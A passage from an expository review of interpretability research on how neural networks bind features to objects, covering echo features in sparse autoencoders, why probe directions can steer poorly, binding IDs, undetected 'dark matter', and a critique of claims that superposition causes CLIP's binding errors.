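This is a weighted sum of 2m vectors. If A is a random rotation in a space with many dimensions, each Avᵢ is nearly perpendicular to all the original vᵢ. Suppose also that x and y are independent and contain only about one feature each. Then z is just what a sparse autoencoder is built to take apart, and a good one should find all 2m directions:

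v₁, …, vₘ, Av₁, …, Avₘ

But vᵢ and Avᵢ stand for the same feature in different positions. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. A list of three items would give 3m directions. With a tensor product, every pair of features can have its own direction, so 1,000 features could produce up to a million directions.

The duplicates preserve the information about which item has the feature, so they are not errors, but nothing in the dictionary marks them as related. A researcher who studies only one direction for red might conclude that the network ignores the colour of the second object, when the other direction encodes it.

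Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a conjecture about real networks. They cite suggestive observations, including the two preposition features and a report of many latents that correspond to predicted next tokens. As a stronger test, they propose looking for a single matrix that maps many features to their suspected echoes. In an n-dimensional space, however, any n linearly independent vectors can be mapped exactly to any n targets by a single matrix, so a good fit to a few hundred pairs could be no evidence for the conjecture. One would have to fit the matrix on some pairs and check whether it predicts others.

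### Why the best probe may be a poor steering vector

Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations, or subtracting one, to change its output. A natural choice is the direction a probe uses to detect the feature. However, Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the direction that best predicted a behaviour was not the one that best changed it. They call this a predict/control discrepancy, and echo features could cause it.

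In one hypothetical example, a layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so that tᵢ becomes tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁. If the network has a direction v for toxic content, the new vector can contain v because the current token is toxic, Av because the previous one was, or both. Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on the last token of each prompt, and that token is always a harmless function word. The probe will learn Av, since v never occurs at that position.

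Now suppose that later layers decide how toxic the next word will be from a score in which the current word has a weight of 0.9 and the previous word a weight of 0.1. If v and Av are perpendicular and have length one, subtracting each possible direction, also scaled to length one, has these effects:

| Direction subtracted | Reduction in the score |
|---|---|
| Av, which the probe uses | 0.10 |
| v + Av, which a probe trained on many tokens might use | 0.71 |
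| 0.9v + 0.1Av | 0.91 |

The probe's direction may predict toxicity perfectly and still have only about a ninth of the best direction's steering effect. The best directions for prediction and steering can differ because prediction depends on the data and steering depends on what the later layers do with the direction. This discrepancy has been observed, but the idea that echo features explain it is a hypothesis.

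Binding also limits what steering can achieve. If a network represents only which features are present, and not which object has them, no steering direction can turn the square blue and leave the circle alone. In a two-slot matrix code, where each slot has a matrix that multiplies its object's features, adding A(blue − red) would recolour only the object in slot A, while adding blue − red without the matrix might do almost nothing.

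Binding IDs pose a different problem, because a common way of steering adds the same vector at many tokens. Suppose a language model answers where person i lives by picking the country j with the largest match between their tags, bᵢᵀHcⱼ. Adding d to every person's tag adds dᵀHcⱼ to country j's score, whoever the question is about. To exchange the homes of persons 1 and 2, d would have to satisfy

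b₁ᵀHc₂ + dᵀHc₂ > b₁ᵀHc₁ + dᵀHc₁

b₂ᵀHc₁ + dᵀHc₁ > b₂ᵀHc₂ + dᵀHc₂

If we add the two lines, the terms with d cancel. The remaining terms imply that the wrong pairs match better in total than the right ones, which contradicts the model's original answers. The vector can make the model name France for both people, but it can't exchange their countries. Adding a common vector to the countries' tags as well doesn't help, because it changes both countries' scores by the same amount. Feng and Steinhardt were able to swap the tags because they changed the two people's tags in opposite directions.

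Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured whether the effects of steering with several latents at once add up, using three language models and six tasks. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed the contributions of different subsets and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They then predicted the effect of removing new subsets, either by adding up individual effects or by also including a term for every pair of latents.

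The latents' individual effects explained most of the variation in many settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, they left about 2 per cent unexplained, compared with 12 per cent when Ma and colleagues replaced the latents with other directions spanning the same space. This is evidence that the latents are useful units for intervention. Adding terms for pairs of latents still improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations of model and task, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Pair terms produced a larger increase, from 0.59 to 0.78, in a separate experiment that combined steering directions on a set of difficult exam questions.

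These interactions affect behaviour, but they aren't necessarily bindings in the representation, because later layers can combine two features even if the original vector is a plain sum. And a code with a separate latent for each conjunction could look perfectly additive in this test, even though it records every pairing.

### Dark matter

Wattenberg and Viégas use "dark matter" for information that a network represents but the usual tools don't find. The tools may miss some of it because it is rare. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for an autoencoder to learn, while "inspiring architecture", if the network gives it a separate direction, may be too rare. This is a conjecture about networks that bind by multiplication.

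Another possible cause is that the information doesn't describe anything, as with binding IDs. A binding ID that tags a nurse and France in one text could tag a dog and a garden in the next, so collecting the inputs with that tag would not reveal a shared meaning. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that the tags might even be effectively random, as long as different entities in a text get different ones. Autoencoders and ordinary linear probes might then find no useful signal.

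Dai and colleagues later used a linear regression to read the order of entities and relations, so a linear tool can detect at least part of the tag if the researcher knows to label tokens by their order. But a reading such as "second entity" does not identify the entity. That requires finding the other token with a matching tag, and neither a list of active latents nor a set of separate feature probes includes this comparison. The tags' effect on answers is well established, but the claim that sparse autoencoders miss the tags is an inference from how sparse autoencoders work.

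Studies of vision models provide direct evidence that linear tools miss information. Huang and colleagues infer from their ColorShape results that most of the decodable binding information in DINOv2's summary token is quadratic. For patches, *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* reports that comparing two patch vectors directly worked better than first assigning each patch to an object and then comparing the assignments. This kind of information is hidden only from tools that examine one direction or one token at a time.

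### Does superposition cause CLIP's binding errors?

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) argue that superposition causes binding errors in CLIP. They argue that single neurons in its image encoder respond to several features, which leads CLIP to attach attributes to the wrong objects.

They made 500 pictures with one to five simple objects, using five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each of the 16 features appeared. They divided each count by the total of all 16 to get the neuron's affinity for that feature. One neuron, for example, responded most strongly to pictures with circles, squares and pink objects.

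Neurons that respond to several features don't by themselves show superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Two features can have perpendicular directions even if every neuron responds to both. The recorded values also come from the output of a linear layer, where there is no particular reason for features to line up with single neurons.

To link mixed neurons to errors, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues scored each pair of features by adding up the two affinities over the 1,000 most selective neurons. In symbols, with aₙ(f) for neuron n's affinity for feature f,

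S(f₁, f₂) = the sum of aₙ(f₁) + aₙ(f₂) over all n

This score doesn't measure whether the features share neurons. Suppose one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares. The score for red and square is (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2. If both neurons instead respond equally to red and square, the score is still (½ + ½) + (½ + ½) = 2. Multiplying each neuron's two affinities and adding up the products would distinguish the two cases, giving 0 for the first and ½ for the second.

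The outcome measures have a similar problem. One is the distance between the average embeddings for two features, and the other is how often an embedding is closest to the average for the wrong feature. Both measure how well features can be told apart, and neither compares pictures that contain the same features in different combinations. A bag of features with perpendicular directions could therefore do well on both without recording which features belong together.

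Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found that pairs with higher scores tended to be closer together and more often confused, but they call the correlation weak. They did not test whether changing the neurons changed the errors, and they leave a more direct causal test to future work. Their conclusion that the findings "establish superposition as a key bottleneck" is therefore much stronger than the evidence. In their heatmaps, the caption "a green square" highlights both a red square and a green circle. This illustrates the error well, but the heatmaps are based on CLIP's score for the match between picture and caption, so they can't show that the image encoder causes it.

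Koishigarina and colleagues' results make it less likely that superposition destroys the pairing in CLIP's image encoder. Linear probes recovered the pairing from the image embeddings, and a single matrix applied to the text embeddings corrected most of the matching errors on synthetic scenes. No change to the text embeddings could have restored a pairing that the image encoder had lost. Superposition might still add interference that hides a weak interaction term, especially in crowded photographs. Testing this would require varying the amount of superposition while keeping the training data and the task the same.

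### Questions that need only a feature's presence

The failure of these tools to capture pairing matters only when the answer to a question depends on which properties belong to which entities. One test is to imagine two entities in the input exchanging a property. If the right answer stays the same, a bag of features is enough. A picture with a dog and a cat still contains a dog if the animals exchange colours. A text that contains an insult still contains it if the speaker and the target trade places, so a probe for toxic language can work without information about who insulted whom. For such questions, simple tools often perform at least as well as more complex ones. Martin-Linares and Ling cite a benchmark in which linear probes or small networks trained on raw activations often matched or outperformed sparse autoencoder latents when labelled examples were available.

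The answer depends on how features are paired for questions such as which driver ran the red light, which patient is allergic to penicillin, or whether the customer threatened the clerk or the reverse. Detecting "threat", "customer" and "clerk" accurately doesn't show who threatened whom. For some questions, such as "Is there a red square?", the pairing matters only when the input contains several objects.

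Feature probes are still useful for the harder questions if something else links the features, as binding IDs do in Feng and colleagues' propositional probes.
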